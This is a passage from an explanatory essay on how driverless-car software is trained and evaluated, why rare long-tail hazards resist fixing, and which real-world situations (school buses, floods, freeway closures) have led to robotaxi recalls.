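They then compared versions of the network in a simulator. In 20 tests that started the car out of position near a curve, the version trained by pure imitation never recovered. Adding the altered recordings fixed half the cases, and the final version recovered in all of them. With a parked car in the way, the final version crashed in 10% of tests, while the others crashed about half the time. Some of these tests began too fast for any driver to get around safely, so the 10% is useful only for comparing the versions. The final version also had a new fault. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

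The final version drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. Its working definition of good driving was to copy people without hitting things or leaving the road. The researchers wrote the penalties for collisions and leaving the road by hand, and they had to choose how much each one counted.

### Why a good match can mean bad driving

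In the ChauffeurNet experiments, the pure imitator's planned paths on 10,000 recorded examples were closer to the human driver's than the final version's were, even though the final version drove far better. This was an open-loop test, in which the car's mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next.

Many researchers nevertheless used open-loop tests to rank their systems, often on nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested a network they called an "impractical toy". It had no camera or lidar data, only the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. Its planned paths were on average 29 centimetres from the human driver's, compared with 37 for the best camera-based system they tested it against. Its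 collision rate was higher, at 0.19% compared with 0.14%, but the difference was two or three cases out of 4,819.

A network that can't detect other cars did so well partly because the test was easy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually right. When they fed blank images to a leading camera-based system, it could no longer detect anything around it, but its planned paths hardly changed. Falsifying its speed reading instead made the paths wildly impractical.

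*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are quick enough to speed up development, and that their problems come from the choice of test data and measurements. Li and colleagues' results give some support to this. Measuring average distance had hidden a weakness in a network that used only the car's own motion, which showed up when they counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. The network's paths did so 2.9% of the time, against less than 2% for UniAD, a system that uses cameras.

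Better measurements may not be enough, though. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, with scores from 0 to 100. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one closed-loop test and react in a second.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others replayed | Closed-loop, others react |
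|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple car-following formula | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open, a simple learned planner | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, an extended version of IDM | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The learned planners predicted the human driver's path well but drove badly, while the formulas predicted it poorly but drove well. In one case, IDM, a formula, scored poorly in the open-loop test because it chose a different lane from the human driver, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open, a learned planner, chose the same lane as the human, then accumulated small errors until it left the road.

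*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the simulated traffic may favour IDM, because the reacting vehicles use a similar formula. That can't fully explain IDM's results, since it did about as well when the other vehicles followed their recordings. A more serious concern is that PDM-Closed chooses its path using a scoring formula that closely resembles the benchmark's. PDM-Closed even beat the human recording when other vehicles reacted, no doubt partly because a recording can't respond to them. Its score of 92 shows that it does well by nuPlan's definition of good driving, which people also had to write.

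### Adding practice

A simulator can let a car practise getting out of trouble if recordings of human driving don't show it how. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained software by combining imitation of more than 100,000 miles of human driving with reinforcement learning, using simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. On the hardest test scenarios, this reduced failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone, which already did well on easy scenarios.

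Good driving here means a weighted mix of driving like people and avoiding penalties for a few bad outcomes. The car keeps people's bad habits if imitation counts for too much, but with too little imitation it may avoid the penalties in strange ways, such as by stopping wherever the simulated traffic reliably goes around it.

In self-play, software learns to drive by practising against copies of itself. Apple's GIGAFLOW project trained its software this way, using no human driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) reports that after training on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, the software averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. At 20 miles per hour, that is about three million miles. This is ten times the distance a human driver covers between police-reported crashes, but the two figures aren't really comparable because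 simulated traffic leaves out much of what happens on a street.

In self-play, good driving means whatever earns the most reward among other cars running the same software. Identical cars could settle on a convention, such as always letting the car on the left go first, that works among themselves but fails around people. GIGAFLOW's software did well in tests based on recorded human traffic, so this problem didn't ruin its driving, but those tests cover only the kinds of encounters in the recordings.

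Developers can discourage private conventions by starting from human driving and penalising the software for moving too far from it. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained an imitator on recordings from Boston, then tested it in a simulated Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in 42% of tests. After it practised by self-play on Singapore's map, without recordings of Singapore's drivers, its success rate rose to over 90%. It also drove more like real Singapore drivers, and its score on a standard measure of realism rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

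The deliberately crude reward gave 1 point for reaching the destination and subtracted 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. If every trip ended either at the destination or in a collision, a car that crashed on 57% of its trips would score the same as one that never moved. Wang and colleagues weren't proposing this as a standard for real roads, and their method also relies heavily on a penalty for straying from human driving. But that penalty pushes the car to drive like people in Boston, including their mistakes. The tests also lasted only nine seconds each, too short to reveal much about rare failures.

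Practice is also more useful if the other traffic is difficult. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a system called ADV-0, in which a second program controls another road user and searches for plausible movements that lower the driving software's score. As the driving software improves, the second program is retrained to find the remaining weaknesses. The "preferences" in the title come from the driving software's own reward, not from human ratings. If that reward ignores something, such as frightening a cyclist without touching her, the second program isn't trained to look for it.

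### More data and broader knowledge

Perhaps imitation mainly needed more examples. In Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh and colleagues (2025) used 500,000 hours of driving, about 350 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. They found that performance improved as a power law of the computing used in training, which means each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by about the same proportion. Closed-loop results improved too, which is good evidence that the models hadn't only become better at predicting recorded driving.

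A power law is encouraging because it makes improvement predictable, but that improvement can require a lot of computing. If, to use an invented figure, ten times the computing cut the error by 20%, halving the error would take about 1,300 times the computing. The software is still judged on how well it predicts what road users did, so a larger model may simply get better at predicting their bad habits. Because ordinary driving makes up nearly all the data, the average error can fall a long way while the software remains poor in emergencies.

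Other researchers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from text and images on the web. Such a model may have learned that a ball in the street can mean a child is behind it, even if no driving recording shows this. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these models. One examines the scene and writes an instruction, such as to slow down and edge left around an accident, and the other turns the instruction into a path. In a simulator, the system scored 4.77 points higher than the best earlier systems overall, and 8.04 points higher on 11 unusual kinds of scene.

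The larger gain on unusual scenes is what we would expect if general knowledge helps. But Gao and colleagues trained both models by imitation. To get enough written instructions, they had another AI model describe what the car did in existing driving data. Good driving here means matching a demonstration and a machine's description of it. That description can be fluent and still give the wrong reason, such as a stop sign when the driver actually slowed because she noticed a child.

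### Asking people to judge

People can often recognise good driving that they couldn't describe or demonstrate. Waymo used this ability in *WOD-E2E*, its 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving, which has 4,021 recorded segments of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. Human raters scored several possible paths for the car, and a system scores well if its planned path is close to one they rated highly. It no longer loses points just for choosing a different sensible path from the recorded driver's.

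This improves on copying one driver, especially in scenes where that driver did something odd. But the test is still open-loop. The car never takes the path, so a rater has to guess, for example, whether an oncoming driver would have braked.

Raters can also disagree for good reasons. If two of them see our left turn with 1.3 seconds to spare, one who drives in a busy city might give it 9 out of 10, and one from elsewhere might give it 3. Both might give 7 to waiting for the next gap. Waiting then has the higher average, 7 to 6, but with two raters from the busy city and one from elsewhere, both choices average 7.

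## Why do new rare situations keep appearing however many miles are driven?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver, about as far as 330 average Americans drive in total over sixty years. They were still getting into situations they couldn't handle. The usual explanation is the long tail, the very large number of situation types that are each rare but together common. If the tail is long enough, a company can fix every problem it finds without improving its cars much.

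### Two worlds that start out alike

Suppose that in two imaginary worlds, a new self-driving car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. The short-tail world has 100 types of these hazards, and the car meets each about once every million miles. The long-tail world has 100,000 types, and the car meets each about once every billion miles.

Suppose also that the first time any car meets a type, engineers fix it perfectly for the whole fleet. If a type turns up at random once every L miles on average, the chance that the fleet hasn't met it after m miles is e^(−m/L). Because all the types within a world are equally common, this is also the share of the original hazard that remains.

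After 10 million miles, about 0.005% (e^−10) of the hazard remains in the short-tail world, compared with 99% (e^−0.01) in the long-tail world. Engineers in the long-tail world have fixed about 995 types, ten times as many as the short-tail world ever had, but their cars now go only 10,100 miles between surprises instead of 10,000.

| Miles driven | Short-tail world: types fixed | Short-tail world: miles between surprises | Long-tail world: types fixed | Long-tail world: miles between surprises |
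|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5 | 11,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 63 | 27,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 100 | 220 million | 995 | 10,100 |
| 1 billion | 100 | No surprises left | 63,000 | 27,000 |

Early on, nobody could tell the two worlds apart by counting failures. After 100,000 miles, the expected counts are 9.5 and 10, and chance alone can easily shift either by three. Even after 300,000 miles, they are only 26 and 30.

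Extrapolating from early progress is therefore risky. In the short-tail world, every 2.3 million miles cuts the hazard by 90%, which fits Karpathy's remark that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. In the long-tail world, the same cut takes 2.3 billion. Real roads presumably have both common and rare hazards, so suppose there are 90 types that the fleet meets once every million miles and 10,000 that it meets once every billion. The car again starts with a surprise every 10,000 miles. After one million miles of driving and fixing, the distance between surprises is 23,000 miles, and after two million it is 45,000.

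Once the fleet has driven 10 million miles, it would travel about 101,000 miles between surprises, because the engineers would have fixed the common hazards but almost none of the rare ones. A manager who had earlier seen that distance roughly double with every million miles driven might have forecast more than 11 million miles. That forecast would be more than 100 times too high, even though it was based on accurate data.

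### Counting what has appeared only once

Repeated hazards are a better clue than failures to whether the tail is short or long. Suppose the company keeps recording types of hazard it has already fixed. In 300,000 miles, the fleet meets about 30 hazards. The chance that at least two of them are of the same type is 99% in the short-tail world and 0.4% in the long-tail world.

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts how the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, while trying to break the Enigma cipher, developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

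Suppose a fleet has recorded 60 encounters with hazards. Four types of hazard account for 40 of them, five types appeared twice each, and ten types appeared once. Dividing the ten types seen once by the 60 encounters gives an estimated one-in-six chance that the next encounter will involve a new type. *STADS* (2018), which applies this method to software testing, inverts that chance to get the expected wait for a new type. Here the wait is six encounters, or 60,000 miles if the fleet meets a hazard every 10,000 miles.

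One sighting may not be enough to train a system, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations seen fewer than a chosen number of times. In our example, the chance that the next encounter is of a type seen at most once is about (10 + 2 × 5)/60, or one in three.

These estimates are rough because there are so few encounters. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) uses a guaranteed upper limit, calculated by adding a safety margin to the Good–Turing figure. At 95% confidence, 60 encounters are too few for the limit to rule out anything, and it takes about 8,500 encounters to shrink the margin to ten percentage points. The method also doesn't estimate how dangerous the unseen types are, and it assumes that future miles will be like past ones.

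### Koopman's ceiling

At a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, supposed that a car had one unsafe surprise per million miles and that its developer tested it for a billion miles (Koopman 2018, *Software Risk and Autonomy*). If there were 100 types of surprise, the developer would see each about ten times. If there were 100,000 types, the developer would see only 1% of them, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

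A company that drives until something fails, fixes it and drives on can remove only the hazards it has met. If each hazard accounts for a tiny share of the total risk, the company may run out of money or patience before the car is safe enough. Koopman called this the heavy tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that cars would have to recognize when they were in a situation nobody had foreseen, and cope with it.

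Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, applied this to the decision to release a car. A developer with 100 million miles of recordings will have missed about 37% of the hazards that each occur once every 100 million miles. Together, the missed hazards could turn up much more often than once every 100 million miles. Koopman and Wagner concluded that companies should admit this uncertainty when they release a car and keep looking for near misses afterwards.

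Even the long-tail world gets safer eventually, so "ceiling" is a slight exaggeration. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, goes further than Koopman and argues that iterative improvement can't handle long tails at all. But in our long-tail world, a fleet with Waymo's 270 million miles would have removed 24% of the hazard. Tesla's customers have driven more than 8 billion miles, enough to remove practically all of it if Tesla could find every hazard in recordings of drives that a person supervised. If there were 10 million types of hazard, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, 8 billion miles would still leave 92% of the hazard.

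Fixing the problems would also take a lot of work. At the rate Waymo's cars were driving in February 2026, one surprise every 10,000 miles would mean 400 new problems a week.

### How long is the real tail?

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and whether rare driving situations follow such a distribution is probably still an open question. The best public numbers come from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes Waymo's collection of rare driving scenes. The team searched 6.39 million miles of recordings with software that picked out 6,888 miles as unusual. Human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, which left 0.03% of the driving.

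The 0.03% figure measures how common unusual driving is, but not how many types there are. It could cover 100 situations that keep coming back or 100,000 that appear once each. The researchers sorted the scenes into 11 groups, one of which was "Others".

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a power law predicts the frequency of risky driving behaviour well. As events get more extreme, their frequency falls much more slowly under a power law than under a bell curve. This is good evidence that very bad behaviour is more common than a simple model would predict. But the finding is about how extreme the behaviour gets. It doesn't show that new types of event keep appearing, because a road could have many extreme events of only a few types.

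Repeated failures are hard to interpret too. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway sections again after the company had installed a fix. Each closure may have been a new type of situation, or the fix may not have worked. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, suspects that bad behavior is especially hard to train out of systems in which one network does most of the driving. Failed fixes matter less if the tail is short. Even if only half of them worked, the short-tail world would have just 0.7% of its hazard left after 10 million miles, because the engineers would get several chances to fix each type.

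### Why a list of situations is never finished

Ordinary things can combine into new situations, which makes it hard for a company to list and test every situation in advance. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) points out that if a situation either has or lacks each of n independent features, there are 2^n possible classes. Three features, such as oncoming traffic or a pedestrian, give eight classes, twenty give about a million, and thirty give more than a billion.

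Most of these combinations don't matter, but some change what the car should do. Koopman gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed sign, the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both arrangements.

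There is also no agreed definition of a "type" of situation. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) includes night driving in its collection of long-tail scenes because 88% of the scenes in its reference data took place by day. *nuReasoning* (2026) counts a scene only if something unusual clearly changes what the car does. An uneventful night drive is therefore long-tail data in the first collection but not in the second. Koopman defines an edge case by what is scarce in the car's own training data, and adds that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment must involve one. This helps engineers decide what data to collect next, but it makes the claim that edge cases cause these mistakes true by definition.

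Broad categories can make a list look finished when it isn't. Suppose engineers in the long-tail world sort the 100,000 types into 100 categories of 1,000 types each, such as "animal in the road" or "lane closed". The fleet meets each category about once every million miles. After 10 million miles it has almost certainly met all 100, but 99% of the hazard remains. If the engineers instead treat every difference in lighting or clothing as a new type, nothing ever repeats and the Good–Turing estimate stays at 100%.

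*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) studied how the number of categories affects the data needed. It used drone recordings of German motorways, which *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) had sorted into ten categories. The method is based on the coupon collector's problem of working out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. If each packet holds one card and all the cards are equally common, a set of 10 takes 29 packets on average, a set of 100 takes 519 and a set of 1,000 takes about 7,500.

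The method adds an imaginary category to allow for those that nobody has seen. If that category accounts for one scenario in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing it. If it accounts for one in a million, the developer needs about three million. So the developer has to assume how rare the unseen situations are before it can work out whether it has enough data.

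The world also changes while companies are collecting data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of electric scooters, which were missing from many training sets when the scooters first appeared. Software would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, even though a scooter can travel at 15 miles per hour, faster than pedestrians usually move. Large fleets have an advantage because each fix applies to more miles of driving. If ten new hazards appear each year and one encounter is enough to fix each for every car, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year will average one such surprise per 20 million miles. A fleet a tenth the size might have one every two million.

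A new city changes how common each hazard is. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, Brooks described his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a stopped vehicle can block a narrow one-way street. The decision to honk depends on whether the vehicle is a ride-hailing car, a garbage truck or a car that someone is helping a frail person out of. He thought there might be thousands or even millions of distinct neighbourhoods, each with its own problems. In Pittsburgh, Koopman's home city, the first driver waiting to turn left customarily goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes. This "Pittsburgh left" would invalidate the assumptions behind our unprotected left turn.

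Suppose a hazard occurs once every 100 million miles in Phoenix and once every 100,000 miles in Boston. A fleet that has driven 10 million miles in Phoenix has a 90% chance of never having encountered it. In Boston, a hundred taxis each driving 190 miles a day would encounter it about every five days.

Under ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, engineers try to shrink the set of unknown, hazardous scenarios until the chance of meeting one is "sufficiently small". According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard doesn't give the number or probability of such scenarios, but suggests 16 methods for estimating the remaining risk.

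### A car need not have seen everything

This arithmetic assumes that each fix covers exactly one type. A system that generalises, or applies what it has learned to new cases, can do much better. A car that has learned to stop for cows and deer may well stop for a llama. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) divides unseen cases into those similar enough to familiar ones for the right answer to carry over and those that are not. If nearly all the dangerous cases are of the first kind, it hardly matters how many types there are.

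If fixing one "animal in the road" case also fixes the other 999, and the same holds for the rest of the 100 categories, the long-tail world behaves exactly like the short-tail world, and 10 million miles are enough. So Koopman's argument depends as much on how many situations one fix covers as on how many exist.

Evidence on how well current systems generalise is mixed. The imitator trained on Boston's traffic did poorly in simulated Singapore until it was also trained there. Xu and colleagues used human raters' scores out of 10 and found that a simple planner built on Google's Gemini model improved from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on rare scenes, and to 7.39 with more cameras and several attempts at each plan. The best system they described scored 7.99, but its developers had trained it with that same score as the reward. Raters gave at least 6 to any path they considered safe and feasible,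 so a system averaging near 8 could still produce many unsafe plans.

Xu and colleagues also found that adding quite different driving data helped systems based on language models more than it helped other designs. They suggested that step-by-step reasoning lets such models carry general knowledge from one setting to another. That would help in unfamiliar situations, but only if the car drives according to its reasoning, and the title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* suggests that it may not.

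A cautious default is another way to cover many types at once. A car can slow down, stop and request help without knowing whether the object ahead is a sofa or a sleeping cow. If it detects 95% of surprises in time and responds safely to all of those, the distance between dangerous surprises immediately rises from 10,000 miles to 200,000 in both worlds. In the long-tail world, fixing one type at a time would take about three billion miles to achieve the same improvement.

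The hard part is detecting the 95%. Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in the cases they haven't trained for. Stopping isn't always safe, particularly on a freeway or a railway crossing, and a car that stops for every odd shadow doesn't work well as a taxi. He regards today's robotaxis as a combination of computer and human driver, and thinks that outside very restricted conditions they will need remote assistance for a long time.

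People also encounter situations they haven't trained for. An average American drives about 824,000 miles in sixty years. In the long-tail world, that driver would meet about 82 hazards, almost certainly no two of the same type. Drivers average fewer than three police-reported crashes over that distance. Even if these hazards caused all of those crashes, people would still handle about 97% of the hazards correctly the first time.

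Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed down because something seemed odd, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see, and he would have hit it if he had driven between the person and the dog. He had no experience of this exact situation, and no list of driving situations would have included it. The story shows that a driver can handle a new situation without training for it, but that doing so can take a lot of general knowledge.

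### What data would settle it

The most useful figure would be how often a car responds correctly to a type of hazard it has never met or been trained on. If this share is rising towards the human level, the car is generalising and the length of the tail matters less each year. If the share stays flat while the number of fixes grows, Koopman is probably right. Developers could measure it by leaving a whole category, such as animals, out of the training data and testing the car on that category. A few hundred distinct cases would be enough to distinguish a 90% success rate from 97%.

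They would need to record repeats as well as failures. Outsiders could then calculate the Good–Turing share for each million miles and see whether it was falling. The company would have to set its definition of a type of situation beforehand, preferably with someone independent, because it could otherwise lower the share by merging categories. A practical definition would put two situations in the same type if a fix for one reliably works for the other. Engineers could check this with variations they hadn't used in training.

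Expansion into new cities can test whether the software generalises. If it does, its first 100,000 miles in each new city should contain fewer surprises than its first 100,000 in the previous one, after allowing for how difficult the streets are. If companies are mostly learning to handle rare situations one by one, surprises should rise again in each unfamiliar city. Waymo has opened in more than a dozen metropolitan areas, so it presumably has enough data to make this comparison.

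## Which situations have defeated driverless cars on the road?

When a company or NHTSA concludes that a vehicle has a safety defect, the company files a recall stating what went wrong and what it will do about it. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually installs new software on its fleet or restricts where the cars may go, rather than sending them to a workshop, and the cars often keep carrying passengers throughout. These filings are the best public record of how driverless cars fail, although the companies write them. Waymo filed five between December 2025 and November 2026, each covering most or all of its fleet.

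| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix still in development when it filed |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software by 29 June |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; fix still in development |
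| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | New software by 6 November |

In some of these cases and several older ones, the software never recognised an important object or sign. In others, it recognised the hazard but responded badly, or it lost information it had held a few seconds earlier. A few failures affected many cars at once, which rarely happens with human drivers.

### Missing what is there

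On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The software was driving, but the car wasn't driverless, because a safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

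The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was about 110 metres away from her, and hard braking on a dry road stops a car from that speed in about 28 metres. But Uber had not designed its software to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later labelled her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily in front of the car.

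The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Full braking during that second would have cut the speed to roughly 17, which people are far more likely to survive. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. An attentive driver would have needed to see only that someone was crossing the road, not whether Herzberg was a cyclist or a pedestrian. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes.

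Eight years later, in the six Phoenix incidents of April 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs, according to NHTSA's recall report. A competent driver would have read the sign and taken another ramp.

In August 2025 one of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, China, with a passenger inside, and bystanders helped her out. Reports at the time mentioned barriers and warning signs around the site. Without a public account of what the sensors recorded, outsiders can't tell whether the software missed the barriers or detected them and planned a path through them anyway.

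### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and on an undivided road this applies to traffic in both directions. The bus also swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must wait until the arm folds back and the lights go off, because children may be crossing.

Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed down for school buses, but some then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's report on the December 2025 recall, this happened because two sensible aims conflicted. Waymo had designed its software to stop for school buses and also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, an update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting Waymo was blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of its way.

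A person can tell that a bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to leave. In the terms of the rulebooks described earlier, Waymo's software should have ranked "stay stopped for a school bus" above "don't hold up a bus", but in some circumstances it did the reverse. Waymo corrected the order in November 2025. The company knew of 12 citations, all from the previous two months, and no collisions.

NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a media report of one car failing to stay stopped, according to its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The school district in Austin then documented 19 violations. Government Technology quoted the district's letter, which described a Waymo passing a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off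 times. Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's overall record but accepted the criticism. He said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

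The violations continued after the fix. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane road. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

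The car's first response was right, and its software had identified the key fact. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo did. The worker may have had a poor view or answered too quickly, but the NTSB had not determined the cause when it published these details. A cautious fix would keep the car stopped whenever its own evidence suggests a school bus, whatever the worker answers. But the car would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus, and nobody could override it.

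In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

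Eight months without a citation is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The incidents NHTSA counted may also have happened mostly last winter, before later updates. If Waymo's records of its encounters with buses this autumn show almost no violations, the query will probably end without much trouble for the company.

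### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, and the car slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek. SFist reported that other Waymos stalled on flooded streets in Austin.

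The usual advice to drivers is to turn around if they can't tell how deep the water is. Many people ignore it, but most would at least stop before entering water that looked dangerous. In this case the software had enough information to stop, so the mistake was in how it responded.

Stopping for every sheet of water is also a mistake. SFist pointed to an earlier video of a Waymo that stopped in traffic for a small puddle, and suggested that Waymo had overcorrected. Engineers have to choose how likely deep water must be before the car stops. If the software can't always tell a harmless puddle from a dangerous flood, lowering that threshold keeps the car out of more floods but makes it block traffic for more puddles. The only ways to reduce both mistakes are to improve the car's perception or to keep it at the depot in heavy rain, which Waymo did while it worked on a permanent fix.

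In May 2024 a Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", so it underestimated the harm of hitting it, a mistake human drivers rarely make. Waymo raised the score and updated its maps. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* also lists recalls over chains, gates and towed vehicles.

### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

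The freeway failures are harder to classify, because Waymo's June recall gave two possible causes, poor recognition and wrong priorities. To get away from a slow truck, for example, the software may choose the lane beyond the cones because it is empty, while a person would understand that it is empty because it is closed.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in San Francisco, told CBS News that during a ride in May he saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

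Waymo's June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and prioritise them over other hazards. It would also slow the car whenever the car might already be in a construction zone, in case it had missed the entrance. According to NHTSA's report, Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a closure. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

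The incidents began again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's new filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Three more followed on 9 November, days after Waymo had tightened its restrictions on the cars. This usual remedy was not enough this time, presumably because the cars could still use freeways where crews could close a lane. None of the eleven incidents caused a crash or an injury.

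The day after three Waymos entered the closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, another encountered a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. Hogan was confused the first time he saw one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

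A Waymo robotaxi sped past stopped traffic and tried to get around Highway Patrol cars, briefly using the shoulder. The Highway Patrol said several officers had to block it with their cruisers before it stayed back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The software must have detected the cruisers, since it steered around them without hitting any, but it apparently treated them as slow vehicles to overtake.

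On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed a freeway ban on both driverless testing and commercial rides, with no end date. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman attributed the ban to "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment.

The California DMV's order barring Waymo from freeways is narrower than the one that took Cruise off the state's roads in 2023. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can restrict one part of a company's driving without suspending the rest, so Waymo kept its service on ordinary streets. That service includes more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

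Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt in the construction-zone incidents. It suspended freeway driving in its other markets too, which California had no power to require. On 19 November it filed the closed-lane recall. The company attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances", in the wording of The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each closure may well have had an odd layout, but eleven incidents in six weeks suggest that odd layouts are fairly common.

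### Losing track of the last few seconds

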